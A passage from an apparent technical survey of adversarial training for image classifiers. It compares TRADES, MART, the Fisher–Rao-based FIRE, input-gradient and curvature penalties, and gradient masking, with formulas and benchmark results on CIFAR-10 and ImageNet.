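TRADES, the best known of these methods, starts from a way of counting errors. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, consider two classes, with labels $y=\pm1$ and a score $f(x)$ whose sign is the predicted class. A model fails on an image under attack if some allowed $x'$ gets the wrong sign. Either the model already misclassifies the clean image, and the attacker need not do anything, or it classifies the clean image correctly but the image lies close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed change to carry it across. No image belongs to both groups, so the two shares add up:

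$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is one minus the clean accuracy, and $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the boundary error. One of their CIFAR-10 networks has 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under PGD-20, so its natural error is 15.08%. Its boundary error is at least the difference between the two accuracies, 28.31%, since a stronger attack might find more failures.

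Both errors are counts, which gradient descent cannot minimise. For the natural error the usual remedy is a smooth surrogate loss $\phi$, such as the logistic loss $\phi(a)=\log_2(1+e^{-a})$. For the boundary error, Zhang and colleagues first drop the condition that the clean prediction is correct, which can only raise the count. What remains is the share of images for which some allowed $x'$ gets a different sign from $x$, so that $f(x)f(x')\le 0$. The label has disappeared from the expression. Since the logistic loss is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or negative, the average of $\max_{x'}\phi(f(x)f(x')/\lambda)$ is an upper bound on this share for any $\lambda>0$. Together the two steps give

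$$R_{\text{rob}} - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi - R_\phi^*\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{x'}\phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big),$$

where $R^*_{\text{nat}}$ is the lowest natural error any classifier can reach, $R_\phi$ is the average surrogate loss on clean images, $R_\phi^*$ is its minimum, and $\psi^{-1}$ is an increasing function that converts excess loss into excess error.

Zhang and colleagues prove that no tighter bound of this kind holds for every data distribution, but the bound can still be loose on a particular task. They trained a network to tell the digits 1 and 3 apart and reported that the two sides of the bound differed by less than 0.007. The robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the quantity it bounds.

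They illustrate the conflict between the two errors with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, whose labels alternate in stripes of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker can always push an input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. The example proves that the two goals can conflict, but it is artificial because the true label itself changes within the attacker's budget. The usual budgets for photographs are meant to prevent this.

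### The TRADES loss and its attack

For more than two classes, TRADES minimises

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \beta\max_{\delta\in S} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)\Big],$$

where $p(x)$ is the vector of class probabilities for image $x$ and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. (Zhang and colleagues write $1/\lambda$ for $\beta$ and use the cross-entropy between the two predictions. This equals the KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction, which no $\delta$ can change, so the attack is the same.)

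TRADES approximates the maximum with PGD. Its attack raises the divergence from the model's clean prediction, whereas the attack in PGD training raises the cross-entropy with the correct label. At $\delta=0$ this divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and an attack that started there would never move. TRADES therefore starts the attack by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel value. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues then took ten steps of 0.007 within a budget of 0.031, which is just under 8/255.

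Searching for a harmful $\delta$ is essential for robustness. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network with an older penalty, which compares the clean prediction with the prediction under random Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 94.64% on clean inputs and 0.15% under PGD-20. Adversarial logit pairing does search for $\delta$, but it uses an attack on the label and penalises the Euclidean distance between logits. Its robustness later collapsed under stronger attacks.

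A WideResNet-34-10 trained using TRADES with $\beta=6$ reached 56.61% accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 47.04% for the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Running the attack for 1,000 steps lowered the TRADES network's accuracy only to 56.43%. TRADES was also the basis of the winning entry, out of about 2,000, in a 2018 competition on robust image classification. Most of TRADES's lead over PGD training disappeared once researchers stopped PGD training early, as the previous section described.

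The theoretical guarantee is also limited to the two-class objective with an exact maximum. Zhang and colleagues describe the extension to many classes as a heuristic. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that approximating the divergence term leaves TRADES uncalibrated, meaning the weights with the lowest loss need not have the lowest error.

### The penalty weight and the accuracy–robustness trade-off

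At $\beta=0$ TRADES is ordinary training. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the best solution is a model that gives every image the same prediction, since its penalty is exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues measured what happens in between with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Weight $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
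| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the penalty weight increases, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy. The gain is about four points between weights of 0.1 and 1, and less than half a point between 3 and 5. The average of the two accuracies peaks at a weight of about 3, so a higher value makes sense only if accuracy on attacked images matters more than accuracy on clean ones. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 lifted robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

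These figures describe one network trained on one dataset. More training data can improve both clean and robust accuracy, as it does in the RobustBench entries trained with generated images, so the trade-off at a given weight depends on the rest of the training recipe. The name "TRADES" also does not identify a single baseline, because papers use different weights. *SORA* (2026) uses a weight of 6, while *Generalist++* (2025) uses a weight of 1 and groups TRADES with methods meant to improve clean accuracy. On the WideResNet of Zhang and colleagues, those two settings differ by 3.7 points in clean accuracy and 7.5 points under PGD-20.

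### MART and misclassified images

The TRADES penalty does not depend on whether the clean prediction is correct. If the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to "dog" for a picture of a cat, the penalty is lowest when it makes the same prediction for every perturbed version of the picture.

In 2020, Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, proposed MART, which treats such images differently. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) gives its loss as

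$$L_{\text{BCE}}\big(p(x+\delta),y\big) + \gamma\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big),$$

with $\gamma=6$ as in the original work. The term $L_{\text{BCE}}$ is a boosted cross-entropy. To the usual $-\log p_y$ it adds a penalty on the likeliest wrong class. The factor $1-p_y(x)$ sets the weight of the KL term for each image. If the model gives the correct class of a clean image a probability of 0.95, the KL term has a weight of 0.3. If it gives the correct class only 0.2, the weight is 4.8, sixteen times as much.

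MART penalises differences between the clean and perturbed predictions most heavily where the clean prediction is wrong. This does not entrench the error, because the first term of the loss pulls the perturbed prediction towards the correct label. Both terms can be small only if the clean prediction moves to the correct label as well, and until then they conflict. *A3T* (2022) describes MART as filling the space around a misclassified image with samples of both the true class and the wrongly predicted one.

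The measured benefit of MART's weighting is uncertain. Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, retrained several methods on a WideResNet-28-10 with additional images. MART reached 87.39% clean accuracy and 56.69% under AutoAttack, while a method built around the additional data reached 89.49% and 59.69%. This shows that the weighting matters less than other choices, but not that it is harmful, because the training recipes differed in more than the loss.

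### The Fisher–Rao distance

Picot and colleagues changed the measure of the gap instead. Their method, FIRE, keeps the structure of the TRADES loss but replaces the KL divergence with the squared Fisher–Rao distance:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\max_{\delta\in S} d\big(p(x),p(x+\delta)\big)^2\Big], \qquad d(p,q) = 2\arccos\Big(\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}\Big)$$

The attack during training is again PGD, now run to maximise $d$. (The method LOAT uses the Fisher–Rao norm of the weights instead.)

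The formula follows from a change of coordinates that replaces each probability $p_i$ with $z_i = 2\sqrt{p_i}$. The probabilities sum to 1, so the squares of the $z_i$ sum to 4, and every prediction lies on a sphere of radius 2. In these coordinates the Fisher information matrix is the identity, so the length of a small step is its ordinary Euclidean length. The shortest path on the sphere between two predictions $p$ and $q$, with coordinates $z$ and $z'$, is an arc of a great circle. Its length is the radius times the angle between the points, and the cosine of that angle is $\sum_i z_iz'_i/4 = \sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}$. The path may pass through probability vectors that the network never produces, so the distance depends only on the two predictions.

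Suppose a model predicts $p=(0.9,0.1)$ for the clean image and $q=(0.6,0.4)$ for the altered one. The sum of square roots is $\sqrt{0.54}+\sqrt{0.04}\approx0.935$. Its arccosine is about 0.363 radians, and the Fisher–Rao distance is twice that angle, or 0.726. The KL divergence is 0.226 from $p$ to $q$ and 0.311 from $q$ to $p$, and half the squared Fisher–Rao distance lies between them at 0.263. These three quantities agree to second order when the predictions are nearly equal, so KL and Fisher–Rao penalties can differ much only when an attack changes the prediction substantially.

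The distance $d$ and the KL divergence differ most when the two predictions are far apart. All coordinates $z_i$ are non-negative, so the angle between two predictions is at most 90 degrees and $d$ is at most $\pi$. It reaches $\pi$ when no class has positive probability under both predictions. The KL divergence has no upper limit, because the term $p_i\log(p_i/q_i)$ grows without bound as $q_i$ approaches zero.

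### The effect of the bound in training

A bound on a penalty's value affects training only through the penalty's gradient. Suppose there are two classes, and let $p$ and $q$ now stand for the probabilities of the first class on the clean and the altered image. As the difference between the altered image's two logits changes, the KL divergence changes at a rate of $|p-q|$ and half the squared Fisher–Rao distance at a rate of $d\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The table shows both rates for a clean prediction of $p=0.99$.

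| $q$ | KL divergence | $\tfrac12 d^2$ | Gradient of KL | Gradient of $\tfrac12 d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.22 | 2.64 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 0.01 | 4.50 | 3.76 | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| 0.0001 | 9.06 | 4.27 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

The Fisher–Rao penalty corrects the model most strongly when the attack has brought the prediction near the decision boundary or moderately beyond it. Once the attack has made the model certain of the wrong class, the Fisher–Rao correction almost vanishes, whereas the KL penalty still corrects the model at nearly full strength. The KL penalty is better if the network can still learn to resist the attack on such images. Otherwise the Fisher–Rao penalty is better, because the KL penalty diverts training from images the network could have learned to defend.

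Both penalties also act on the clean prediction. Here the gradient of the KL divergence is $p(1-p)$ times the gap between the clean and altered logit differences, a gap that has no upper limit, while the gradient of $\tfrac12d^2$ cannot exceed $\pi/2$. A network that is badly fooled on many images can therefore reduce its KL penalty considerably by becoming less confident on clean images. This may be one reason FIRE keeps more clean accuracy in some of the tests below, though those tests do not isolate the effect.

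The choice of measure hardly changes the attack used in training. With two classes, both measures increase as the altered prediction moves further from the clean one, so their gradients with respect to the image point the same way. PGD with an $\ell_\infty$ budget uses only the signs of the gradient, so it takes identical steps under either measure. With ten classes, the gradient directions can differ.

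KL has another problem on tasks with hundreds of classes. *THAT* (2021) points out that classes with almost no probability then account for most of the TRADES penalty, and replaces that penalty with a comparison of the network's internal features. *D2R* (2025) treats this sensitivity to small probabilities as an advantage, so it adds a KL term to a squared-error loss. Switching to the Fisher–Rao distance would not obviously help, because square roots also magnify small probabilities.

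### The Gaussian model

Picot and colleagues' theoretical case for FIRE rests on a model small enough to compute every possible trade-off. Inputs have two dimensions, the two classes are equally likely, and each class follows a Gaussian distribution, with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a shared covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The classifier is logistic regression with two weights and no offset, and the attacker has an $\ell_2$ budget of $\epsilon=0.1$. The natural and robust errors are then

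$$\Phi\left(\frac{-\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}}\right) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi\left(\frac{\epsilon\|\theta\|_2-\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Rescaling $\theta$ changes neither error, so one angle describes every classifier, and turning it through a full circle traces all reachable pairs of accuracies. The classifier with the best clean accuracy scores 78.4% on clean inputs and 18.3% under attack. The one with the best robust accuracy scores 60.8% and 30.9%.

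Some classifiers between these two are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other classifier improves one accuracy without lowering the other. Picot and colleagues trained classifiers with each loss over a range of penalty weights. Those trained with FIRE covered all the Pareto-optimal points, while those trained with TRADES missed a segment that included the classifier with the best average of the two accuracies.

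This is a numerical result for one random choice of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, although Picot and colleagues call it a proof. The choice is also extreme, because the class means are only 0.096 apart, which is less than the attacker's budget. A model that always gave the same answer would be 50% accurate under attack, while the best classifier on the curve is 30.9% accurate. Standard adversarial training sets both weights to zero in this setting.

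Another of their experiments weakens the geometric explanation. The squared Hellinger distance, a standard statistical measure, equals $2(1-\cos(d/2))$, where $d$ is the Fisher–Rao distance, so the two always rank pairs of predictions in the same order. Yet training with the squared Hellinger distance covered only about half of the Pareto-optimal points. Because both penalties rest on the same geometry, FIRE's advantage in this model must come from how quickly its penalty grows with the gap between predictions, and possibly from the optimiser.

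### FIRE and TRADES on images

In their abstract, Picot and colleagues claim that FIRE simultaneously improves clean and robust accuracy by up to 1% and reduces training time by 20%. To test this, they trained each model five times, using PGD with ten steps for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 40 steps for MNIST. They tested the models with AutoAttack at its standard settings. They set FIRE's weight to 12, which gave a clean accuracy close to that of TRADES on CIFAR-10, and kept this value for the other datasets.

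With TRADES trained under FIRE's settings, the gains on CIFAR-10 were 0.14 points of clean accuracy and 0.98 points of robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100 they were 1.41 and 0.53 points, and on MNIST the two methods were within a fifth of a point of each other. Neither CIFAR dataset thus shows a full point on both measures at once. For CIFAR-10 the paper also reports other methods, all on a WideResNet-34-10:

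| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.56% | 44.07% | 10 h 51 min |
| PGD training with early stopping | 85.64% | 51.72% | 42 h 01 min |
| TRADES, original settings | 84.79% | 52.12% | 17 h 49 min |
| TRADES, FIRE's settings | 85.84% | 50.47% | 13 h 49 min |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 85.96% | 50.52% | 11 h 02 min |
| FIRE | 85.98% | 51.45% | 11 h 00 min |

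With its original settings, TRADES is 0.67 points more robust than FIRE and 1.19 points less accurate on clean images. The average of clean and robust accuracy is 68.72% for FIRE, 68.68% for PGD training with early stopping and 68.45% for TRADES, with standard deviations between runs of 0.12 to 0.44 points. On this evidence, the three methods are about equally good but balance clean accuracy and robustness slightly differently. TRADES and early stopping therefore also perform similarly when the networks are equally wide.

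FIRE is faster, but probably not because of the distance it uses. Picot and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because FIRE's penalty takes five operations and KL takes six. But these operations involve only ten probabilities per image, so their computation is negligible compared with the repeated passes through a large network. A more likely explanation is differences in the code, since they ran each method's official implementation.

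Comparing distances at a fixed weight is unreliable because their scales differ. For nearly equal predictions, $d^2$ is about twice the KL divergence, so FIRE's weight of 12 acts like a weight of 24 on KL, four times the TRADES setting. The squared Hellinger distance is about a quarter of $d^2$, so its place in the table means little unless its weight was tuned separately.

The most informative experiment is therefore one in which Picot and colleagues tuned both losses in the same way, varying the weight from 0 to 50 with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and two runs per setting. Where clean accuracy was below 80%, the two losses gave nearly the same trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Above 80%, FIRE, which uses the Fisher–Rao distance, had up to one point more clean accuracy at the same robust accuracy. KL reached a slightly higher maximum robust accuracy, 44.21% against 43.57%, but its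 clean accuracy at that setting was 78.69%, compared with 81.23% for FIRE at its own maximum.

### Recent comparisons

Additional data has not made the choice of distance more important. With half a million extra images, FIRE scored 59.97% under AutoAttack, while the best competing method in the same test scored 59.69% with a standard deviation of 0.26 points. The revised KL penalty from the previous section gained similarly little.

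The choice between a penalty and plain adversarial training can matter more when a model starts from pretrained weights. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared TRADES with PGD-style training on 40 pretrained networks and six small datasets, tuning every configuration separately. Both losses used the same ten-step attack on the cross-entropy, at a budget of 4/255, so the comparison tests only TRADES's penalty and not its own attack. TRADES did better overall, and its advantage grew with network size. The two were about equal on networks built around attention, the mechanism used in transformers. One small network appears in the published ranking with both losses. Its accuracy, averaged over clean images, three kinds of attack and common corruptions such as blur, was about 49% with TRADES and 43% with PGD-style training.

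That benchmark concerns small datasets and does not compare KL with other distances. Still, it suggests that penalising the gap between predictions is worth trying when labelled images are scarce.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, move the KL divergence from the training loss into the attack. They object that an attack on the cross-entropy can raise the loss without changing the predicted class. One of their methods therefore maximises the sum of the cross-entropy and the KL divergence from the clean prediction, then trains on clean and perturbed images with ordinary cross-entropy. Adding the KL term does not rule this problem out, because the divergence can also grow while the predicted class stays the same. They trained with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 but ran AutoAttack with an $\ell_2$ budget of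 0.5, so their AutoAttack results are not comparable with the $\ell_\infty$ figures for TRADES and FIRE.

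## Penalties on the norm and curvature of the input gradient

TRADES, MART and FIRE run PGD during training to find the altered image that they compare with the clean one. A penalty on the input gradient avoids this search. If the loss is nearly linear around a clean image, the gradient there determines how much the worst allowed change can raise the loss, so training can reduce that rise by penalising the gradient.

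### The dual norm

Let $g=\nabla_x L$ be the input gradient at a clean image. For a small change $\delta$, the loss rises by about $g^\top\delta$. Hölder's inequality limits this product to $\|\delta\|_p\,\|g\|_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$, and some $\delta$ always reaches the limit. So, to first order,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x)+\epsilon\,\|g\|_q .$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual of the norm that limits the attacker's change to the input. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, it is the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute entries of $g$, and the worst change is the FGSM step. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, so for an $\ell_2$ budget the worst change points along $g$. For an $\ell_1$ budget, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, the dual norm is the largest absolute entry of $g$, and the worst change puts the whole budget on one input value.

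For a linear classifier with score $w^\top x+b$, the most an attacker can lower the score is exactly $\epsilon\|w\|_q$. If $w=(3,-1,2)$, the budget $\epsilon$ is 0.1, and an input of the positive class has a score of 0.5, the attacker has to lower the score by more than 0.5 to change the predicted class.

- An $\ell_\infty$ attacker changes the input by $(-0.1,\,0.1,\,-0.1)$. This removes $0.1\times(3+1+2)=0.6$, and the classifier gets the input wrong.
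- An $\ell_2$ attacker moves straight against $w$, by about $(-0.080,\,0.027,\,-0.053)$. This removes $0.1\times\sqrt{14}\approx0.374$, and the classifier is still right.

The $\ell_2$ attacker fails partly because the same numerical budget allows a smaller change under $\ell_2$ than under $\ell_\infty$. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker's change has a Euclidean length of 0.173, and an $\ell_2$ attacker with that budget would remove 0.648 and succeed.

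Even here, the formula is approximate for the loss, because the loss is a curved function of the score. Under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, the logistic loss rises by 0.270, from 0.474 to 0.744, while the formula predicts a rise of 0.227. In a deep network, the scores are also curved functions of the input.

### Double backpropagation and its cost

The formula suggests adding $\lambda\|\nabla_x L\|_q$ to the training loss. Drucker and LeCun proposed a penalty of this kind in the early 1990s, long before anyone studied adversarial examples, because they expected a network less sensitive to its input to do better on new data. Their method, double backpropagation, penalises the squared Euclidean length of the gradient. One backward pass computes the input gradient, and a second differentiates through the first to find how the weights affect the gradient's length.

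Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, count five passes through the network per batch for this method, compared with two for ordinary training and eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps. On their hardware, a batch took 1.85 seconds with this method, 0.75 with ordinary training and 2.94 with adversarial training. Training with the penalty therefore takes about two and a half times as long as ordinary training. It also uses more memory, because the second differentiation needs the intermediate results of the first.

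Finite differences avoid the second derivative. For the $\ell_1$ norm, compute $g$ once, hold its signs fixed and take a step of size $h$:

$$\|g\|_1\approx\frac{L(x+h\,\mathrm{sign}(g))-L(x)}{h}.$$

With $h=\epsilon$ and a penalty weight of $\epsilon$, the clean loss cancels and the training loss becomes $L(x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g))$, which is exactly the FGSM training loss. FGSM training and the gradient penalty therefore both approximate the same objective. The penalty uses the slope at the clean image, while FGSM training uses the average slope across the whole budget.

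Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove a version of this for any norm. Training on the average of the clean loss and the loss after a one-step attack equals, to first order, penalising the dual norm of the input gradient with weight $\epsilon/2$. They checked this by training small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ gradient penalties, with one-step attacks in both norms, and with seven-step PGD. All of these gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. But the test attack could change each pixel value by only 0.5% of its range, or about 1.3/255, which is a sixth of the usual limit of 8/255. The first-order formula is much more likely to hold for changes this small than at 8/255, where FGSM training and PGD training can produce completely different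 networks.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested double backpropagation as a defence on images of digits, house numbers and letters. Their networks resisted FGSM examples transferred from other models, and usually did so better than networks trained on FGSM examples when the perturbations were large. They acknowledged that these networks seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks. They also chose the penalty weight using results on transferred examples, so the experiments provide little evidence about robustness against an attacker who knows the model.

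Their more interesting result came from a pilot study in which 11 people looked at MNIST digits altered to make a network classify each one as a chosen wrong digit. Participants agreed with the network's classification for 16.4% of the images when the network had a gradient penalty, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network. Attacks on the penalised network more often had to change which digit people saw.

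### Small gradients for the wrong reason

A model with a small loss gradient is not always robust. Multiplying the weights and offset of the linear classifier above by 20 raises its score from 0.5 to 10 but leaves every decision the same, so the $\ell_\infty$ attacker still succeeds with the same change to the input. The $\ell_1$ norm of the logistic loss gradient nevertheless falls from 2.27 to about 0.005, because the model's predicted probability is now close to 1, where the loss curve is nearly flat. A gradient penalty therefore favours this rescaling, which is a simple case of gradient masking.

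Jacobian penalties close this loophole by acting on the logits instead of the loss. The Jacobian has one row per class, and row $i$ is the gradient $\nabla_x z_i$. The loss gradient is a sum of these rows with coefficients that shrink to zero as the model becomes certain of the correct class. The usual penalty, $\sum_i\|\nabla_x z_i\|_2^2$, has no such coefficients, and in the example it would grow by a factor of 400. Computing it exactly takes one backward pass per class, which is expensive for a thousand classes. A cheaper estimate multiplies the logits by independent standard normal numbers, adds them up and differentiates the sum once. The squared length of the result equals the full penalty on average. (Averaging the squared loss gradient over labels drawn from the model's own prediction gives another penalty, the trace of the input Fisher information matrix, which a later section covers.)

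Removing the loophole does not by itself give a better defence. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tried the cross-Lipschitz regulariser, which penalises differences between the gradients of the class scores. At high penalty weights, it gave a much worse trade-off than the penalties on the loss gradient.

### Input dimension

Goodfellow and colleagues estimated that FGSM raises the loss by $\epsilon mn$, where $m$ is the mean absolute gradient entry and $n$ is the number of input values. This suggests that vulnerability grows in proportion to $n$. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that $m$ shrinks as $n$ grows, because standard initialisation gives each weight a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its unit. For a single linear unit, $m$ is then about $1/\sqrt n$, so the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient grows like $n/\sqrt n=\sqrt n$.

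They proved the same growth for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks with random initial weights, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. A 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same $\ell_\infty$ budget should do about seven times as much first-order damage to an untrained network.

To see whether training removes this effect, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 pixels per side by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds values but no information. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size, but the gradient norms of trained networks grew like $\sqrt n$, and vulnerability grew with them. PGD training weakened this growth and eventually removed it, though accuracy was starting to fall by then. The extra vulnerability therefore came from the networks rather than the data.

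In the same experiments, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images as training went on. Any gradient penalty that acts only on training images may therefore be much less effective on new ones, similar to robust overfitting, where robustness on the training images carries over poorly to test images.

### Where the first-order estimate fails

The gradient describes the loss at one point, but an attacker can use the whole budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, add the next term of the expansion, $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. Let $c$ be the rise in loss that causes an error and $\nu>0$ the largest eigenvalue of $H$. Under this quadratic approximation, the smallest harmful change $r^*$ satisfies

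$$\|r^*\|_2\;\ge\;\frac{\|g\|_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|_2^2}}-1\right).$$

The bound is exact when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. With $c=1$, the distance to the nearest error in that case is:

| Gradient length | No curvature | $\nu=4$ | $\nu=24$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| 0 | unlimited | 0.71 | 0.29 |

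Halving the input gradient doubles the distance to the nearest error if the loss is linear. At a curvature of 24, halving it barely increases that distance, and even with a gradient of zero there is an error 0.29 away. A gradient penalty can therefore make the gradient small at every training image and still barely improve robustness.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that adversarial training removes much of this curvature. They took a ResNet-18 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and trained it for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples, which sharply reduced the large eigenvalues of $H$. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 61.0% under FGSM and from 0.2% to 56.9% under PGD-20. When the loss is close to linear, one gradient step finds nearly the best attack, so PGD is only slightly stronger than FGSM. The average cosine between the gradient and the direction of greatest curvature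 also rose from 0.43 to 0.90, which makes the bound above fairly tight for such networks.

### Penalties on curvature

To find out whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without adversarial examples. Their method, CURE, starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $H$, which equals the average of $\|Hz\|_2^2$ over random Gaussian directions $z$. It never computes $H$. A difference between two gradients gives the product with $z$:

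$$Hz\approx\frac{\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)}{h}.$$

The step $h$ should not be tiny. The logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so their exact second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and their gradients change only at the boundaries between pieces. A larger step crosses some of these boundaries, so comparing the gradients at its two ends measures the change.

Only a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues are large, so averaging over random directions would waste computation. CURE instead picks a direction likely to have high curvature. *The Dark Side* (2022), which applies CURE to finding faulty patterns in chip layouts, gives the penalty as $\|\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2$ with $z$ along the gradient. GradAlign, the penalty that stabilises FGSM training, compares only the directions of two such gradients, whereas CURE also penalises a change in their length.

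| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| CURE, WideResNet-28-10 | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial training, smaller network | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Adversarial training, wider network | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe CURE's robustness as on par with that of adversarial training, which is generous, since CURE is 7.4 points less robust on the smaller network and 4.4 on the wider one. The adversarial-training figures are those Mądry and colleagues published for their own networks, so the training recipes also differ. The experiment still supports the claim that reducing curvature improves robustness. Ordinary training of the same two networks gave 0.0% accuracy under PGD-20, while a penalty on curvature alone achieved most of the robustness of adversarial training, as far as PGD-20 can measure it.

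Local linearity regularisation, which Qin, Martens and colleagues proposed in 2019, penalises the error of the first-order formula itself. For each image it looks for the allowed change where the loss departs furthest from its linear approximation:

$$E(x)=\max_{\delta\in S}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta^\top\nabla_x L(x)\big| .$$

No allowed change can therefore raise the loss above $L(x)+\epsilon\|g\|_q+E(x)$. This bound holds exactly, so a model is robust over the entire budget if $L(x)$, the gradient norm and $E$ are all small. The method penalises $E$ together with the predicted linear rise. Finding $E$ requires a search by gradient steps, which reintroduces the inner maximisation, but the search can be short if the loss is already nearly linear. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) describes the method as exchanging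 a geometric penalty for fewer PGD steps.

### Gradient-norm training on ImageNet

For years, researchers regarded plain gradient penalties as clearly inferior to adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues make the strongest case against this view. They trained a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, on ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. Their loss was 0.8 times the cross-entropy plus 1.2 times $\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, with $\epsilon=4/255$, which is close to the first-order worst-case loss. The network saw no attacked images. For comparison they used the leading adversarial-training recipe of the time, with three PGD steps and the same pretrained starting point, and they tested with AutoAttack:

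| Training | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training (PGD-3) | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

At 4/255, the penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy in 63% of the computing time. Raising the penalty weight from 1.2 to 1.4 increased robust accuracy by almost a point and reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

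The gap widens from 0.4 to 1.2 to 4.5 points as the budget doubles twice. A first-order method should show this pattern, because the terms it ignores grow faster than the budget. Adversarial training at 4/255 is also not the best preparation for smaller budgets, which may explain part of the pattern. Measurements inside the allowed set are consistent with the first-order explanation. At clean images, the two robust networks had the same average gradient length, 0.31, and almost the same curvature relative to that length. Along the path from a clean image to its attacked version, gradient and curvature rose faster in the network trained with the penalty, and its loss overtook that of the adversarially trained network.

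FGSM training, the other approximation to the same objective, did worse. With a random start it collapsed in the usual way, and at epoch 57 the model had 52% accuracy under FGSM but less than 10% under a 100-step PGD attack. Training with the gradient penalty did not collapse in 100 epochs.

A defence that shrinks gradients may only be hiding them from attacks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran AutoAttack, which includes one gradient-free attack, and made several other checks. Doubling the iterations of the gradient-based attacks raised their success by 0.02 points. Examples transferred from the adversarially trained network left 63.59% accuracy, whereas a direct PGD attack left about 54%. If the gradients were masked, the transferred examples would be expected to reduce accuracy more than the direct attack. These results make severe masking unlikely, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues relied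 on the variety of attacks within AutoAttack and did not design one for this defence.

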